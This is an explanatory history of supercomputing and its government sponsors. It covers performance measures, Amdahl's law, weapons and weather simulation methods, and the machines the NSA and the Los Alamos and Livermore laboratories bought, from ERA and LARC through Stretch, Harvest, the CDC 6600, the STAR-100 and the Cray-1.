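# The history of supercomputing and its government sponsors

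## What a supercomputer is and why governments buy them

A supercomputer is one of the fastest computers of its time. It runs calculations that an ordinary computer could not finish soon enough to be useful, and most of them simulate physical processes such as storms, airflow around a wing, or nuclear explosions. Governments have been the main buyers since the 1950s, and the American government has been the largest. Reed, Gannon and Dongarra (2022) write in *Reinventing High Performance Computing* that for sixty years the fastest machines came almost exclusively from the United States, which built them for its national laboratories. The general pattern is right, but the claim slightly overstates American dominance, since Japanese and Chinese machines have ranked first several times since the 1990s.

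The National Research Council's *Getting Up to Speed* (2005), a review of American supercomputing, describes supercomputers as systems that come "close to the best currently achievable sustained performance" on demanding problems, so the speed required keeps rising. When Buzbee, Metropolis and Sharp surveyed the field for the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in 1983, "supercomputer" meant a Cray-1 or a CYBER 205, with a peak of a little over 100 million operations per second. About 75 such machines existed. A single Nvidia chip of the mid-2020s has a peak some 400,000 times higher. Officials who define supercomputers by a specific speed therefore have to keep changing it. In 1994 the US Commerce Department, which licenses exports, raised its threshold from 195 to 1,500 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

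### Counting operations

The usual unit of supercomputer speed is the floating-point operation per second, or FLOP/s. A floating-point number is written in a binary form of scientific notation. Some bits hold the digits and others hold an exponent, which sets the position of the point, so the same format can express the width of an atom or a star. One addition or multiplication of two such numbers is one operation. Each prefix is a thousand times larger than the one before, from mega (10^6) through giga, tera and peta to exa (10^18).

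A speed in FLOP/s means little without the length of the numbers used. Physical simulation mostly uses 64-bit numbers, called double precision, which carry about 16 significant decimal digits. It needs this precision because each step starts from the rounded results of the previous one, so errors can build up. Training an AI model consists largely of matrix multiplications, for which 16-bit numbers, with only about three digits, are precise enough. An AI company's exaFLOP/s is therefore not equivalent to a weapons laboratory's. Chip makers have designed for the AI market. *Hardware Trends Impacting Floating-Point Computations In Scientific Applications* (Dongarra, Gunnels and colleagues, 2024) lists peak speeds of 67 teraFLOP/s at 64 bits and 989 at 16 bits for Nvidia's H200 chip, and 40 and 2,250 for its successor, the B200. Double-precision speed fell while 16-bit speed more than doubled,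 raising the ratio between them from about 15 to 56.

Peak speed is also a poor guide to the speed users get. Schwitters, Abarbanel and colleagues (2003), in *Requirements for ASCI*, reviewed the programme that bought computers for the American weapons laboratories and found that weapons codes ran at between 0.5 and 15 percent of peak. This is usually because memory cannot supply data fast enough. Xue, Droegemeier and Weber (2008), in *Numerical Prediction of High-Impact Local Weather*, give the example of a Pentium 4 processor with a peak of 7.6 gigaFLOP/s. If every operation reads two 8-byte numbers from memory and writes one back, the chip must move 182.4 gigabytes a second to run at peak, but its connection to memory could carry only 6.4.

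### Three ways to go faster

In the first decades of supercomputing, most of the gain in speed came from faster circuits. A vacuum tube took about a hundred-thousandth of a second to switch, a single transistor about a ten-millionth, and an integrated circuit about a billionth. By 1983, as Buzbee and colleagues explain, switching was so fast that a machine's cycle time depended on how long a signal took to cross its wires. They extrapolated from past gains and estimated that a single processor could reach at most about three billion operations per second. The forecast was fairly close, as the Pentium 4 exceeded it two decades later by a factor of two and a half.

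Vector processing does more arithmetic with the same circuits. A vector processor applies one instruction to a whole row of numbers, so it can stream them through its arithmetic units without interpreting a new instruction for each one. The third approach is to use many processors on one job.

Vector and parallel machines are limited because they speed up only part of a program. Gene Amdahl, then at IBM, used this argument against advocates of many processors. Amdahl (1967) observed that housekeeping, the work of moving and organising data, took up about 40 percent of the instructions in production runs and seemed inherently sequential. A special-purpose machine might halve that share but was unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. Housekeeping would then limit the computer to five to seven times the speed of a sequential one, however many processors shared the other work.

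The paper contains no equation. The formula that now goes by the name of Amdahl's law appears in Los Alamos Science's *The Efficiency of Parallel Processing* (1983), which credits the model to Ware. Let p be the share of the work that processors can divide among themselves, and N the number of processors. If the job takes one unit of time on one processor, the sequential part still takes 1 − p, and the rest shrinks to p/N. So:

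speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

If 95 percent of a program can run in parallel and the buyer has 1,000 processors, the speedup is 1/(0.05 + 0.00095), or about 19.6. Adding more processors could not raise it above 20.

| Share of work in parallel | Speedup on 16 processors | Speedup on 1,000 processors | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.4 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 95% | 9.1 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 99% | 13.9 | 91 | 100 |
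| 99.9% | 15.8 | 500 | 1,000 |

A program that is 95 percent parallel runs fairly well on 16 processors, but on 1,000 its performance depends almost entirely on whether the last percent of the code can run in parallel. Real machines do worse than the table shows because processors also spend time exchanging data and waiting for one another. Los Alamos Science adds a term for this overhead. If that term grows with the number of processors, adding more eventually slows the job down.

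Amdahl's formula assumes that the problem stays the same size, but buyers of supercomputers often want to solve a bigger one. If a job has 5 hours of sequential work and 95 hours of parallel work, the user might refine the model until the parallel work is 1,000 times larger while the sequential work stays the same. The new job would take 100 hours on 1,000 processors and 95,005 hours on one, a speedup of about 950. Justin Rattner of Intel made the same point in a note to the 2007 reprint of Amdahl's paper. A laboratory that wants a more detailed model in the same time can therefore avoid most of the limit that a weather office faces when it wants the same forecast sooner.

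### The two calculations of weapons design

Weapons designers want detailed simulations because a nuclear weapon amplifies energy in stages, so small errors early on become large errors in the predicted yield. Chemical explosive compresses plutonium, which then fissions. In a thermonuclear weapon, the X-rays from this first stage implode a second. Completely fissioning a kilogram of plutonium releases about 20 million times the energy of a kilogram of TNT, according to the National Academies' *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (2023).

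One of the two main calculations tracks the weapon's material. The program divides the weapon into a mesh of cells and stores the density, velocity, temperature and other properties of each. At each small time step, it calculates how much mass and energy move between neighbouring cells and updates every cell. Schwitters and colleagues say such meshes have up to billions of points. The arithmetic for each cell has also grown, from about 200 operations per step in a code of the early 1960s to 20,000 in a modern one, according to MacKenzie (1991), who drew on interviews at Livermore.

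The other calculation follows the neutrons, and doing this on a mesh takes a great deal of computing. The program must record how many neutrons are travelling in each direction and at each energy at every point in space, so the mesh has six dimensions instead of three. With 100 divisions along each dimension, the table of neutron counts has a trillion entries, and the program must recompute it at every step.

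Stanislaw Ulam, a mathematician at Los Alamos, thought of a way round this in 1946 while considering a card game. The Monte Carlo method, named after the casino, uses random numbers to follow individual neutrons. The program draws a random distance to the neutron's next collision, with odds that depend on the material. Then it draws the outcome: the neutron bounces off, a nucleus absorbs it, or a nucleus splits and releases more neutrons, which the program also follows. After enough of these neutron histories, the averages stabilize. Hutterer (2026), in *From Monte Carlo to Exascale*, compares the method to throwing a billion pieces of confetti into a room and recording where each one lands. The extra dimensions matter much less than they do for a mesh, but the random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of histories, so one more decimal digit of accuracy takes 100 times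 the work.

The two calculations favor different computer designs. Mesh codes apply the same operations to long rows of cells, which suits a vector processor. A Monte Carlo code follows individual neutrons, and up to 30 percent of its instructions may be branches, points at which the program chooses between paths. A laboratory that runs both needs a machine that processes rows well and handles other work tolerably. MacKenzie, in *The Influence of the Los Alamos and Livermore National Laboratories*, suggests that the nature of weapons work inclined the laboratories towards machines that evolved gradually from sequential designs and away from radically parallel ones.

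### What a finer mesh costs

Halving the width of every cell in a three-dimensional mesh multiplies the number of cells, and the memory needed, by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. It also halves the time step, and so doubles the number of steps, because in the usual kind of code a wave must not cross more than about one cell per step, or the solution becomes unstable. The total work therefore rises by a factor of 2^4 = 16. An engineering software manual reports a test, under the heading *How the mesh affects the stable time increment and CPU time*, in which halving the element size in all three directions multiplied the processor time by 16.67.

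Weather models need a smaller increase in computing power for a finer grid. Their layers are already thin compared with the width of their cells, so forecasters mainly refine the horizontal grid, and Xue and colleagues estimate that each halving of cell width takes 8 times the computing power. Going from 12-kilometre cells to the 1-kilometre cells that can represent individual thunderstorms still takes 12^3, or 1,728, times the computing power.

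The fourth-power rule helps explain why government laboratories can always give a sound technical reason for buying a faster supercomputer. Because the computation in a three-dimensional simulation grows with the fourth power of resolution, a machine 1,000 times faster, the step from terascale to petascale, makes the cells only about 5.6 times narrower. Some of the physics happens at much smaller scales than that improvement can reach. In solid high explosive, the reaction happens in a layer some tens of microns thick, roughly a ten-thousandth of the size of the surrounding device. One well-known simulation of a single cubic millimetre of explosive took about a billion cells, and the National Academies judged that even exascale machines could not predict the detonation of solid explosive from first principles.

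### Deadlines and queues

Weather forecasting and codebreaking were the other early public uses. The first practical experiments in computer forecasting ran on ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, about three decades after L. F. Richardson set out the idea in the late 1910s. Forecasts must be finished before the weather they predict. Xue and colleagues estimated that a 30-hour storm forecast for the continental United States at 1-kilometre spacing would take 70 hours on 3,000 processors of the day. Codebreakers also have deadlines, but much of their work is comparing and counting strings of bits, and FLOP/s is a poor measure of how fast a computer does this. The US National Security Agency, which breaks foreign codes, co-sponsored the 1983 conference on supercomputing at Los Alamos.

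Buyers distinguish capability from capacity. Capability is the most computing power a machine can apply to one problem, and its buyer cares about time to solution. Capacity is the total work that all the machines get through, usually as many smaller jobs at once, and its buyer cares about cost per unit of work. At Los Alamos and Livermore, a routine two-dimensional simulation occupies 4 to 32 nodes, the individual computers that make up a large machine, for an hour to a week. The laboratories call the rare giant runs "hero" calculations, and one used 4,990 nodes of the Trinity machine for three to four months. An owner can split a capability machine into many small ones, but joining separate clusters to run one large problem seldom works, because neighbouring parts of the simulated mesh must exchange data at every step and the connections between clusters are too slow.

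The distinction matters when a legislature asks whether it has to pay for the biggest machine. In its report on the 2003 budget, a US Senate committee suspected the weapons programme of an "insufficiently justified, desire to aggressively acquire larger and faster computing assets". JASON (2003), a group of scientists who advise the government, quoted this in its briefing. The group's full report, by Schwitters and colleagues, partly supported the committee's suspicion. It found that the worst shortage was in capacity, where demand was twice the supply, and that the laboratories could put off the few very largest jobs at moderate risk. But it also expected the most demanding jobs to need a petaFLOP/s machine within ten years, fifty times faster than the best the laboratories then had.

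### Paying, ranking and restricting

Governments fund supercomputers, compete to have the fastest ones, and restrict their export. Reed and colleagues put the first three American exascale systems at roughly $600 million each, plus another $1.8 billion for the accompanying software and research. Countries compete for places on the TOP500, a list that researchers have compiled since 1993. It ranks the world's fastest computers by their speed on HPL, a program that solves a large system of linear equations. When a Japanese machine took first place in 2002, it caused alarm in Washington. Export restrictions have included the MTOPS threshold of 1994 and later American controls on sales to China, where the supercomputing centres responded by developing their own processors and network hardware.

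## The weapons laboratories and codebreakers as first customers

Government codebreakers were the first regular customers for the fastest computers in the United States. Snyder (1964), in *History of NSA General-Purpose Electronic Digital Computers*, counts 750 punched-card machines at the predecessors of the National Security Agency (NSA) by the end of the Second World War. The Navy's codebreaking unit also had engineers who had spent the war designing electronic equipment, and it did not want to lose them to civilian jobs.

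Three Navy reserve officers, Howard Engstrom, William Norris and Ralph Meader, proposed to continue the Navy's secret codebreaking work in a private company. Their backer was John Parker, a glider manufacturer in St Paul, Minnesota, whose military contracts ended with the war, according to the biography *John E. Parker*. The Navy could not tell Parker what the company would make, but senior officers vouched for it. According to the VIP Club, a society of the firm's retirees, Parker put in $20,000 and secured a $200,000 line of credit, and Engineering Research Associates (ERA) opened in January 1946. The National Research Council found that 40 of the 55 people in ERA's founding technical group came from naval communications intelligence in Washington.

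ERA's first general-purpose computer, code-named Atlas, reached the Navy in December 1950 and cost about $950,000. Its memory was a spinning magnetic drum, so reading a number that had just passed the head meant waiting almost a full turn, up to 17 thousandths of a second. Programmers could renumber the positions around the drum so that the next number reached the head just as the machine was ready for it, which cut the wait to as little as 32 millionths of a second. ERA sold a nearly identical machine commercially as the 1101, and later sold a nearly identical version of a second Atlas as the 1103.

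Volume production began in 1953, with 20 ERA 1103s and 19 IBM 701s. IBM called the 701 the Defense Calculator. Seidel, in *From Mars to Minerva* (1996), credits the idea to Cuthbert Hurd, a recruit from the Oak Ridge nuclear laboratory who persuaded Thomas Watson Jr, IBM's future chief executive, when the Korean War broke out. The National Research Council overstates the military's share when it writes that all 39 machines went to the Defense Department. IBM installed the first 701 at its own headquarters, and the last went to the Weather Bureau. Others went to Los Alamos and Livermore, which belonged to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The machines still went mainly to defence users if nuclear weapons work counts as defence.

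Los Alamos at first built its own computer, the MANIAC, finished in 1952. By the mid-1950s, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Computing on the mesa* (2020), buying or leasing a computer was better value than building one. Livermore, founded in 1952, bought its computers from the start. Its first, a UNIVAC, had a memory of only 1,000 words, and by early 1954 more than 60 physicists there were designing weapons or writing programs, according to Lokke's *Early Computing and Its Impact on Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory* (2007).

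### LARC

Around the end of 1954 Livermore told manufacturers that it wanted a much faster computer built from transistors. IBM and Remington Rand, which had by then absorbed ERA, both made offers. Livermore chose Remington Rand, which it already knew from the UNIVAC and which could deliver sooner. In September 1955 the laboratory ordered the Livermore Advanced Research Computer, or LARC, for $3 million, with delivery due in 1958.

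LARC divided its work between two processors, one for arithmetic and one to run the tapes, printers and drums. The arithmetic processor left a short command in memory, and the second processor carried it out while the calculation continued. In a 1959 paper quoted in *Univac LARC Links*, the designer J. Presper Eckert estimated that a second processor with a full instruction set could take over half of the first one's work, and that each percent it added to the cost would bring up to eight percent more speed.

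Manufacturing difficulties delayed the machine by 27 months, to June 1960 in Lokke's account, though Cole's *The Remington Rand Univac LARC* dates its delivery to March. It could do 125,000 floating-point multiplications a second, 25 times as many as the IBM 704, which had replaced the 701. It met or exceeded every specification but ran $13 million over budget, more than four times the contract price. The only other buyer was a Navy research centre, so the company had almost no sales over which to spread the cost.

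Livermore then used LARC less than it had planned. During the delay, Fortran had spread through the laboratory. This IBM programming language let physicists write something close to ordinary algebra instead of spelling out each machine instruction. LARC had no Fortran, and Livermore began negotiating for one only in 1960. A month after LARC arrived, so did the first IBM 7090, which ran the laboratory's existing programs unchanged at about six times the speed of the 709 before it. Few programmers wanted to go back to machine-level code for a computer of which only two would ever exist. LARC did run a major weapons code when the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, and the physicist Chuck Leith used it to simulate the weather of the northern hemisphere. Some of its technology went into Sperry Rand's commercial UNIVAC III. (Remington Rand had merged with Sperry in 1955.)

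### Stretch

IBM wanted the Livermore order mainly to catch up. The *Timeline of the IBM Stretch/Harvest Era (1956-1961)* quotes a memo in which Ralph Palmer, who led IBM's move into electronics, admitted that the company was behind its competitors in components and circuits in 1954 and 1955. Palmer wrote that Stretch was meant "to force IBM by commitment into a lead position". IBM had put millions into the research but told the NSA that it lacked the money to build a machine to test the results.

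In 1955 IBM offered the NSA the first Stretch computer for a fixed $3.5 million. Snyder writes that the agency's technical staff considered this a great bargain but turned it down, because IBM had not proved the high-speed memory and because they wanted a design closer to their own needs. Los Alamos then accepted "substantially the same proposition", so it probably paid a similar price. The contract of November 1956 called for delivery in May 1960, and IBM aimed to make the machine 100 times faster than the 704.

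Better components could supply only part of that factor. The 7090, which used Stretch's transistor technology, was about six times faster than the vacuum-tube 709, so much of the rest had to come from doing several things at once. While Stretch's arithmetic unit executed one instruction, a "look-ahead" unit fetched the next instructions and the numbers they needed. The main memory took about two microseconds per request, but its separate banks could handle several requests at the same time. If a program branched in an unexpected direction, some of the look-ahead work was wasted, a drawback for Monte Carlo codes, which had many branches.

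IBM shipped Stretch to Los Alamos in April 1961, eleven months late. The laboratory rated it at about 35 times the speed of the 704, and IBM's history gives 30 to 40 times. Seidel mentions a separate target of 240 times for Monte Carlo work, which Stretch also missed.

Livermore made the shortfall expensive for IBM. In December 1960 it ordered its own Stretch for $13.5 million. IBM's engineers had become careful in their public claims about speed, and Livermore wrote exact operation times into the contract, such as 2.48 microseconds for a multiplication, with a tolerance of ten percent. Tests in early 1961 showed the machine running at four to five times the speed of a 7090, while the contract target was eight times. IBM cut the price to $7.78 million, honoured existing orders and withdrew Stretch from sale. The new price was 58 percent of the old one and the measured speed was 50 to 63 percent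 of the target, so customers paid roughly the price per unit of speed that IBM had promised. IBM lost money on every machine, and only nine went into service.

Stretch was a good purchase for Los Alamos. It was the fastest computer in the world when it arrived, and its memory could hold all the data for a two-dimensional weapons code. Designers could therefore rework weapons between shots during the 1962 test series, Operation Dominic. The laboratory kept the machine until 1971.

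IBM also benefited from Stretch, despite losing money on it. The 7090 line used Stretch's transistor circuits and core memory. The System/360 family of 1964, which dominated business computing for decades, adopted Stretch's eight-bit byte, memory protection (which stops one program from overwriting another) and standard way of attaching equipment. Lokke judges that the profits from these machines more than covered the loss.

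### Harvest

After refusing the first Stretch, the NSA paid IBM for studies: $821,203 for fast memory, $828,340 for the design of a codebreaking computer and $337,443 for a tape system. It also cleared IBM engineers to learn what the machine was for. Lack of clearance had hurt Nomad, an earlier computer project with Raytheon that had cost about $3.25 million by the time the agency cancelled it in 1954. Raytheon's project manager had failed to obtain full clearance, so the agency could not properly explain the problems the machine had to solve. Snyder also blames the agency for signing the contract before the design was ready and for having too few technical staff to supervise it.

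The new studies led to Harvest, a Stretch computer with an extra unit for processing streams of characters. The unit read two streams from memory, compared or combined them character by character by preset rules, and wrote out a third stream. It could also treat a character as an address in a table and look up the entry there or add one to a counter. This let the machine count how often each letter occurred in a long text without a separate instruction for every letter.

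In 1957 a group of agency programmers and engineers estimated how long Harvest would need for 15 typical problems. They expected it to be faster than existing equipment on all of them, usually by a factor of two to 200. The finished system took 0.3 microseconds to handle a character instead of the planned 0.2, but its tapes ran at the planned speed, about 100 times that of IBM's standard drives. It arrived in January 1962, about 15 months late and 32 percent over the original estimate.

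The terms of payment had changed during the project. In *Call to C. R. Green regarding HARVEST, 25 October 1960*, the IBM engineer Kolsky (1960) noted a fixed price for the central computer, shared costs for the tape system, and reimbursement without a fee for the codebreaking unit. After the overruns, IBM agreed to deliver everything for an extra $3.3 million and to absorb any costs beyond that. There was no penalty for lateness, but Kolsky's notes still describe "a very unhealthy situation with the customer".

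IBM built only one Harvest, which the NSA used for 14 years. Harvest influenced IBM's commercial computers through the parts it shared with Stretch. The memory study covered two designs. IBM abandoned the very fast one, which used magnetic cores with several holes, in 1960. The larger, slower one worked nearly as planned, and IBM used that type of memory in the 7090.

### Los Alamos chooses between IBM and Control Data

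By the mid-1960s Los Alamos needed a successor to Stretch. The test-ban treaty of 1963 had moved nuclear tests underground, where they cost more, and designers relied more on simulation to avoid failures. The fastest machine available was the Control Data 6600, which was four to six times as fast as Stretch. IBM proposed a series of computers, none much faster than the one before, that Los Alamos would trade in as newer models appeared.

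The selection committee voted narrowly for IBM. The 6600 was very hard to program and could not recover automatically from a programming error. Control Data also could not yet match IBM's support, software or disk storage, and IBM was cheaper. Then, in late 1965, IBM backed out of the agreement. Los Alamos signed with Control Data, which had meanwhile made its machines faster and more reliable, and the first 6600 arrived in August 1966. IBM's large machine of that generation, the System/360 Model 91, did not ship until the following February.

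The change of supplier was less smooth than later accounts made it look. *Purchasing Power* (Cameron, 2017) summarises historical research that found a bitter argument between the laboratory's computing experts and the machines' users over what computing at Los Alamos was for. One result was a new computing division. The first decision had gone against raw speed, the priority outsiders associate with a weapons laboratory.

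### How much the laboratories shaped the machines

In *The Influence of the Los Alamos and Livermore National Laboratories*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie argues that the two laboratories did much to define "supercomputer" as the fastest machine for floating-point arithmetic that technology allows at a given time. Their influence on particular designs was small by comparison. MacKenzie only speculates that weapons codes and conservative designs are linked.

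The first claim fits the contracts well. The weapons laboratories made floating-point speed the market's measure of performance. Livermore bought Stretch on the basis of its floating-point times, and LARC's fame rested on the same measure. The NSA was just as important a customer, but its work depended much less on floating-point speed. The claim fits the early years less well. The National Research Council's history draws on the work of the economist Kenneth Flamm, who traces the American computer industry to government funding of many kinds. In that account, the NSA was the main sponsor of high-performance computing for most of the 1950s, and the AEC's laboratories took a leading role only towards the end of the decade.

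MacKenzie's point about designs needs more qualification. Los Alamos scientists held ten planning meetings with IBM's engineers and, according to Seidel, shared responsibility for Stretch's instruction set. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory lists examples of its own influence on manufacturers, including changes it made to a Digital Equipment Corporation computer that the company adopted in its next model. But many of the older examples are software, and the laboratory compiled the list itself. Stretch also had to serve the NSA and commercial buyers, and MacKenzie partly attributes its unwieldy design, with 735 instructions, to these competing demands. The codebreakers' influence may have been clearer. The eight-bit byte suited one of their requirements, and the NSA sponsored a small transistor computer, Solo, that Philco later sold as the Transac S-1000, which Snyder calls the first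 commercial transistorised computer. Sperry Rand developed thin-film memory under an NSA contract, as *Univac Third Gen* notes, and used it in its commercial machines.

The laboratories do look conservative in these cases, though mostly for a different reason from the one MacKenzie suggests. Livermore's programmers preferred the 7090 to LARC because their programs already ran on it. Los Alamos first rejected the 6600 because it was hard to program and poorly supported. Any organisation that had spent years on its software might have chosen the same way, whether or not its codes were full of branches. The laboratories were not always cautious, either. The historian Nicholas Lewis describes how Sidney Fernbach, who ran computing at Livermore, feared diminishing returns from conventional designs, and the laboratory helped develop Control Data's unconventional STAR-100. MacKenzie himself treats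 disappointment with that machine as what committed the laboratories to the mainstream, so their conservatism came partly from experience.

Flamm's emphasis on government money also needs adjusting, because the government paid far less for LARC and Stretch than the machines cost. It mainly acted as an anchor customer, whose early and assured order gives a company a reason to develop a product. The manufacturers covered much of the rest. This suited IBM, which could use the results in thousands of business computers, but it suited Sperry Rand less well. Neither company built another flagship scientific computer for years. William Norris, one of the Navy codebreakers behind ERA, had already left Sperry Rand with a group of its engineers in 1957 to found Control Data, and the intelligence agencies helped pay for the new company's first computer.

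## Control Data, Cray and the vector machines

Control Data's best-known engineer was Seymour Cray, who had started at ERA and followed Norris out of Sperry Rand. Bell writes in *Supercomputers* (2015) that Cray's designs and their derivatives defined supercomputing for thirty years from 1964. Cray wanted to build a machine 50 times faster than the 1604, Control Data's first computer. In 1962 the company let him set up a laboratory in his home town of Chippewa Falls, Wisconsin, well away from head office. There he and a small team that included James Thornton designed the 6600.

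### The 6600

The team packed silicon transistors tightly into small modules to shorten the wires between circuits, as Thornton explains in *Design of a Computer* (1970). They cooled the modules with Freon because air could not carry away the heat. The 6600 had a cycle time of 100 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), about a tenth of what was usual at the time.

Most computers of the day had one arithmetic unit, which finished each operation before it began the next. The 6600 had ten units that could work at once. Two multiplied floating-point numbers, one divided them and one added them, while the other six handled whole numbers, logic, shifts, addresses and branches. A multiplication took 10 cycles and an addition 4. A single unit of the same speed would need 24 cycles to work out a × b + c × d. On the 6600, the second multiplication could start one cycle after the first, so the answer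 was ready after about 15 cycles.

A control circuit called the scoreboard kept the units from interfering with each other. It passed an instruction to its unit if the unit was free and no earlier instruction had reserved the register (a small, fast store) where the result would go. The instruction could then wait in the unit for its inputs while later ones went ahead. Thornton writes that a typical program kept at least two or three units busy. Ordinary programs benefited without being rewritten, which was not true of the vector machines that followed.

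Ten small peripheral processors handled input and output, where LARC had used a single extra processor. Each had 4,096 words of memory and ran its own program. It could drive a printer or a disk, move data in and out of central memory, and make the central processor switch to another job. In an early operating system, one of the ten supervised the whole machine. The ten shared one set of arithmetic circuits, which served each of them for 100 nanoseconds in every 1,000, so they cost less than ten separate computers would have.

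The 6600 could reach about three megaFLOP/s, though Fortran programs usually ran at about 0.5. Livermore received the first one in September 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *CDC 6600 CPU cabinet (4 of 4)*. The National Research Council dates the first shipment to 1966, which must be too late, because the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), a federally funded institute in Colorado, had one in use by the end of 1965. Control Data sold more than 100. Published prices range from $2.4 million to around $7 million, the figure in NCAR's *CDC 6600*, probably because some buyers ordered much more memory and other equipment.

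The announcement of the 6600 in 1963 infuriated Thomas Watson Jr, who asked in a memo how IBM had lost its lead to a laboratory of 34 people, "including the janitor". IBM quickly announced faster System/360 models, and Control Data's sales dried up. The Computer History Museum writes that IBM never shipped its "6600 killer", although the Model 91 did reach a few customers. Control Data brought an antitrust suit, which IBM settled four years later with cash and a computer services company, together worth more than $600 million by the museum's count.

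### Pipelines and the STAR-100

Cray's next machine, the 7600, became the world's fastest computer in 1969. Its arithmetic units were pipelined, meaning that they divided each operation into stages, like an assembly line. On each cycle, every pair of numbers in a pipelined unit moves to the next stage and a new pair enters the first. If multiplication has seven stages, the first product appears after seven cycles and another follows every cycle after that. Sixty-four multiplications then take 7 + 63 = 70 cycles instead of 7 × 64 = 448.

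A pipeline saves time only while new numbers keep arriving, and a vector instruction ensures a steady supply by applying to a whole row of numbers. Control Data's first vector processor, the STAR-100, was Thornton's project. It began in 1965, when Livermore asked for a 100-megaFLOP/s machine, according to *The CDC Cyber 205*, a short history from the University of Edinburgh.

The STAR streamed its rows of numbers, or vectors, directly from main memory through the arithmetic unit and back to memory. A vector could therefore be very long, but each instruction began with a delay while the machine fetched the first numbers from slow memory and passed them through every stage. Knight, Poole and Voight (1975), in *System Balance Analysis for Vector Computers*, use a simple formula for this. For a vector of n numbers:

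time = startup + n / rate

A 64-bit multiplication on the STAR took 156 cycles of 40 nanoseconds each, or 6.24 microseconds, to start. It then delivered one product per cycle, or 25 million per second. Multiplying ten pairs of numbers took 6.64 microseconds, 94 percent of it startup, so the machine ran at 1.5 megaFLOP/s. With 1,000 pairs it reached 21.6 megaFLOP/s. A vector needed 156 numbers to reach half of full speed. Addition of 64-bit numbers was faster, with a startup of 94 cycles and a rate of 50 million per second, but that rate was still only half of what Livermore had asked for.

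Knight and colleagues applied the timings to a common engineering problem, a large set of linear equations in which each unknown is linked only to others near it in the list. Their results imply a speed of about 7.5 megaFLOP/s for 10,000 equations if the vectors are at most 100 numbers long, and about 16 megaFLOP/s if they are at most 300. Real programs probably ran slower, since the timings came from the manufacturer's documentation. The disks were also a problem, because with the shorter vectors the main part of the solution needed 13.3 seconds of computing and 13.5 seconds to move data to and from the slower of the two available drives.

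Programs also contain scalar work, which does not fit into vectors and must be done one number at a time. The STAR was slow at it because it sent single numbers through the same long pipelines as vectors, as Patterson and Hennessy explain in *Vector Processors*. They suspect that the designers paid too little attention to Amdahl's law. Suppose, for illustration, that the STAR did scalar work at half the speed of a 7600 and vector work at nine times its speed. A program that took an hour on the 7600, with 30 minutes spent on scalar work and 30 on work that fits into vectors, would take longer on the STAR. The vector work would take a little over three minutes, but the scalar work alone would take an hour, however fast the STAR processed vectors.

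Los Alamos had hoped to buy Cray's 8600, but Control Data cancelled it, and the AEC and Livermore then pressed Los Alamos to sign for a STAR. In late 1973 Los Alamos staff tested a nearly finished STAR and found it slow on anything but long vectors. Control Data had based the design on sample programs from Livermore. According to Lewis, these programs represented neither laboratory's work and were too easy to expose the flaw. Los Alamos negotiated its way out of the contract, but Control Data held Livermore to its order for two STARs.

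### How the Cray-1 used registers

The 8600 was roughly four 7600s in one box, and it had become too complex to work reliably. Cray wanted to start again, but Control Data was short of money and already committed to the STAR. In 1972 he left and founded Cray Research, with backing from Wall Street investors.

The new company announced the Cray-1 in 1975. Russell (1978), in *The CRAY-1 Computer System*, describes its main innovation, eight vector registers that each held 64 numbers close to the arithmetic units. Longer vectors went through in segments of 64. To calculate B × C + D for 64 sets of numbers, the machine worked as follows:

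1. Load instructions copied the values of B, C and D from memory into three vector registers, at one number per clock period of 12.5 nanoseconds.
2. A multiply instruction sent B and C through a seven-stage pipeline. The first product came out after seven periods, and the others followed at one per period.
3. An add instruction took each product as soon as it reached its register and sent it, with the matching value of D, through a six-stage pipeline.
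4. A store instruction copied the sums back to memory.

Cray called the overlap in the third step chaining. It cut the arithmetic from about 140 clock periods to about 80, because the adder did not have to wait for the last product. While both pipelines were full, the machine completed two operations per period, for a peak of 160 megaFLOP/s at 80 million periods a second. Cray's patent, *Computer vector register processing* (1978), contrasts the small delay of working between registers with the much longer startup of working from memory.

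The table compares the speeds of the two machines in megaFLOP/s. The STAR's speeds come from the formula above, and the Cray-1's come from Russell's timings of Fortran loops, which include the time spent loading and storing the numbers.

| Vector length | STAR-100, B × C | Cray-1, B × C | STAR-100, B × C + D | Cray-1, B × C + D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 9.6 | 1.9 | 12.6 |
| 100 | 9.8 | 20 | 12.5 | 29 |
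| 1,000 | 21.6 | 21.6 | 28.6 | 32 |

On vectors of ten numbers, the Cray-1 was more than six times as fast as the STAR. On vectors of 1,000, the two machines multiplied at the same speed and the STAR added nearly twice as fast, so the STAR was a good machine for a narrow range of problems. The Cray-1 fell far short of its peak of 160 million floating-point operations per second in these loops because it could move only one number per clock period to or from memory, and a single multiplication needs three such moves. It came close to its peak only when a program did a lot of arithmetic on numbers already in the registers. Russell cites independent tests that found a sustained rate of 138 million.

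The Cray-1 was also more flexible. The STAR required the numbers in a vector to be adjacent in memory, whereas the Cray-1 could read numbers spaced at any constant interval, which let it read a table by row, column or diagonal. According to Russell, vector instructions became worthwhile at a length of two to four numbers on the Cray-1 and 100 or more on the earlier machines. Patterson and Hennessy give a lower figure for the earlier machines, over 50, but this is still more than ten times the Cray-1's.

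Cray arranged the cabinet as an open cylinder to keep the wires short. Signals also had to arrive together, so the designers made every signal path the same length, and between 10 and 20 percent of the chip packages served only to lengthen a path. Cooling was harder. The machine produced about four times as much heat per cubic inch as the 7600, and the small Minnesota company that made the cooling bars took a year and a half to produce a good one.

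The machine's Fortran compiler automatically turned a program's innermost loops into vector instructions, but at first it skipped any loop that contained a branch. Monte Carlo codes therefore gained little from the vector hardware. They still ran well, because the Cray-1 was also the fastest scalar computer in the world. Russell considered this scalar speed necessary in "what is often an unvectorizable world".

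### The trial at Los Alamos

The weapons laboratories at Livermore and Los Alamos both wanted the first Cray-1. Livermore had just taken delivery of its two STARs, and Congress would not let it buy another untested computer, so the machine went to Los Alamos. Lewis concludes that if Livermore had not played a part in the STAR's failure, Los Alamos might not have received the credit for introducing the Cray-1.

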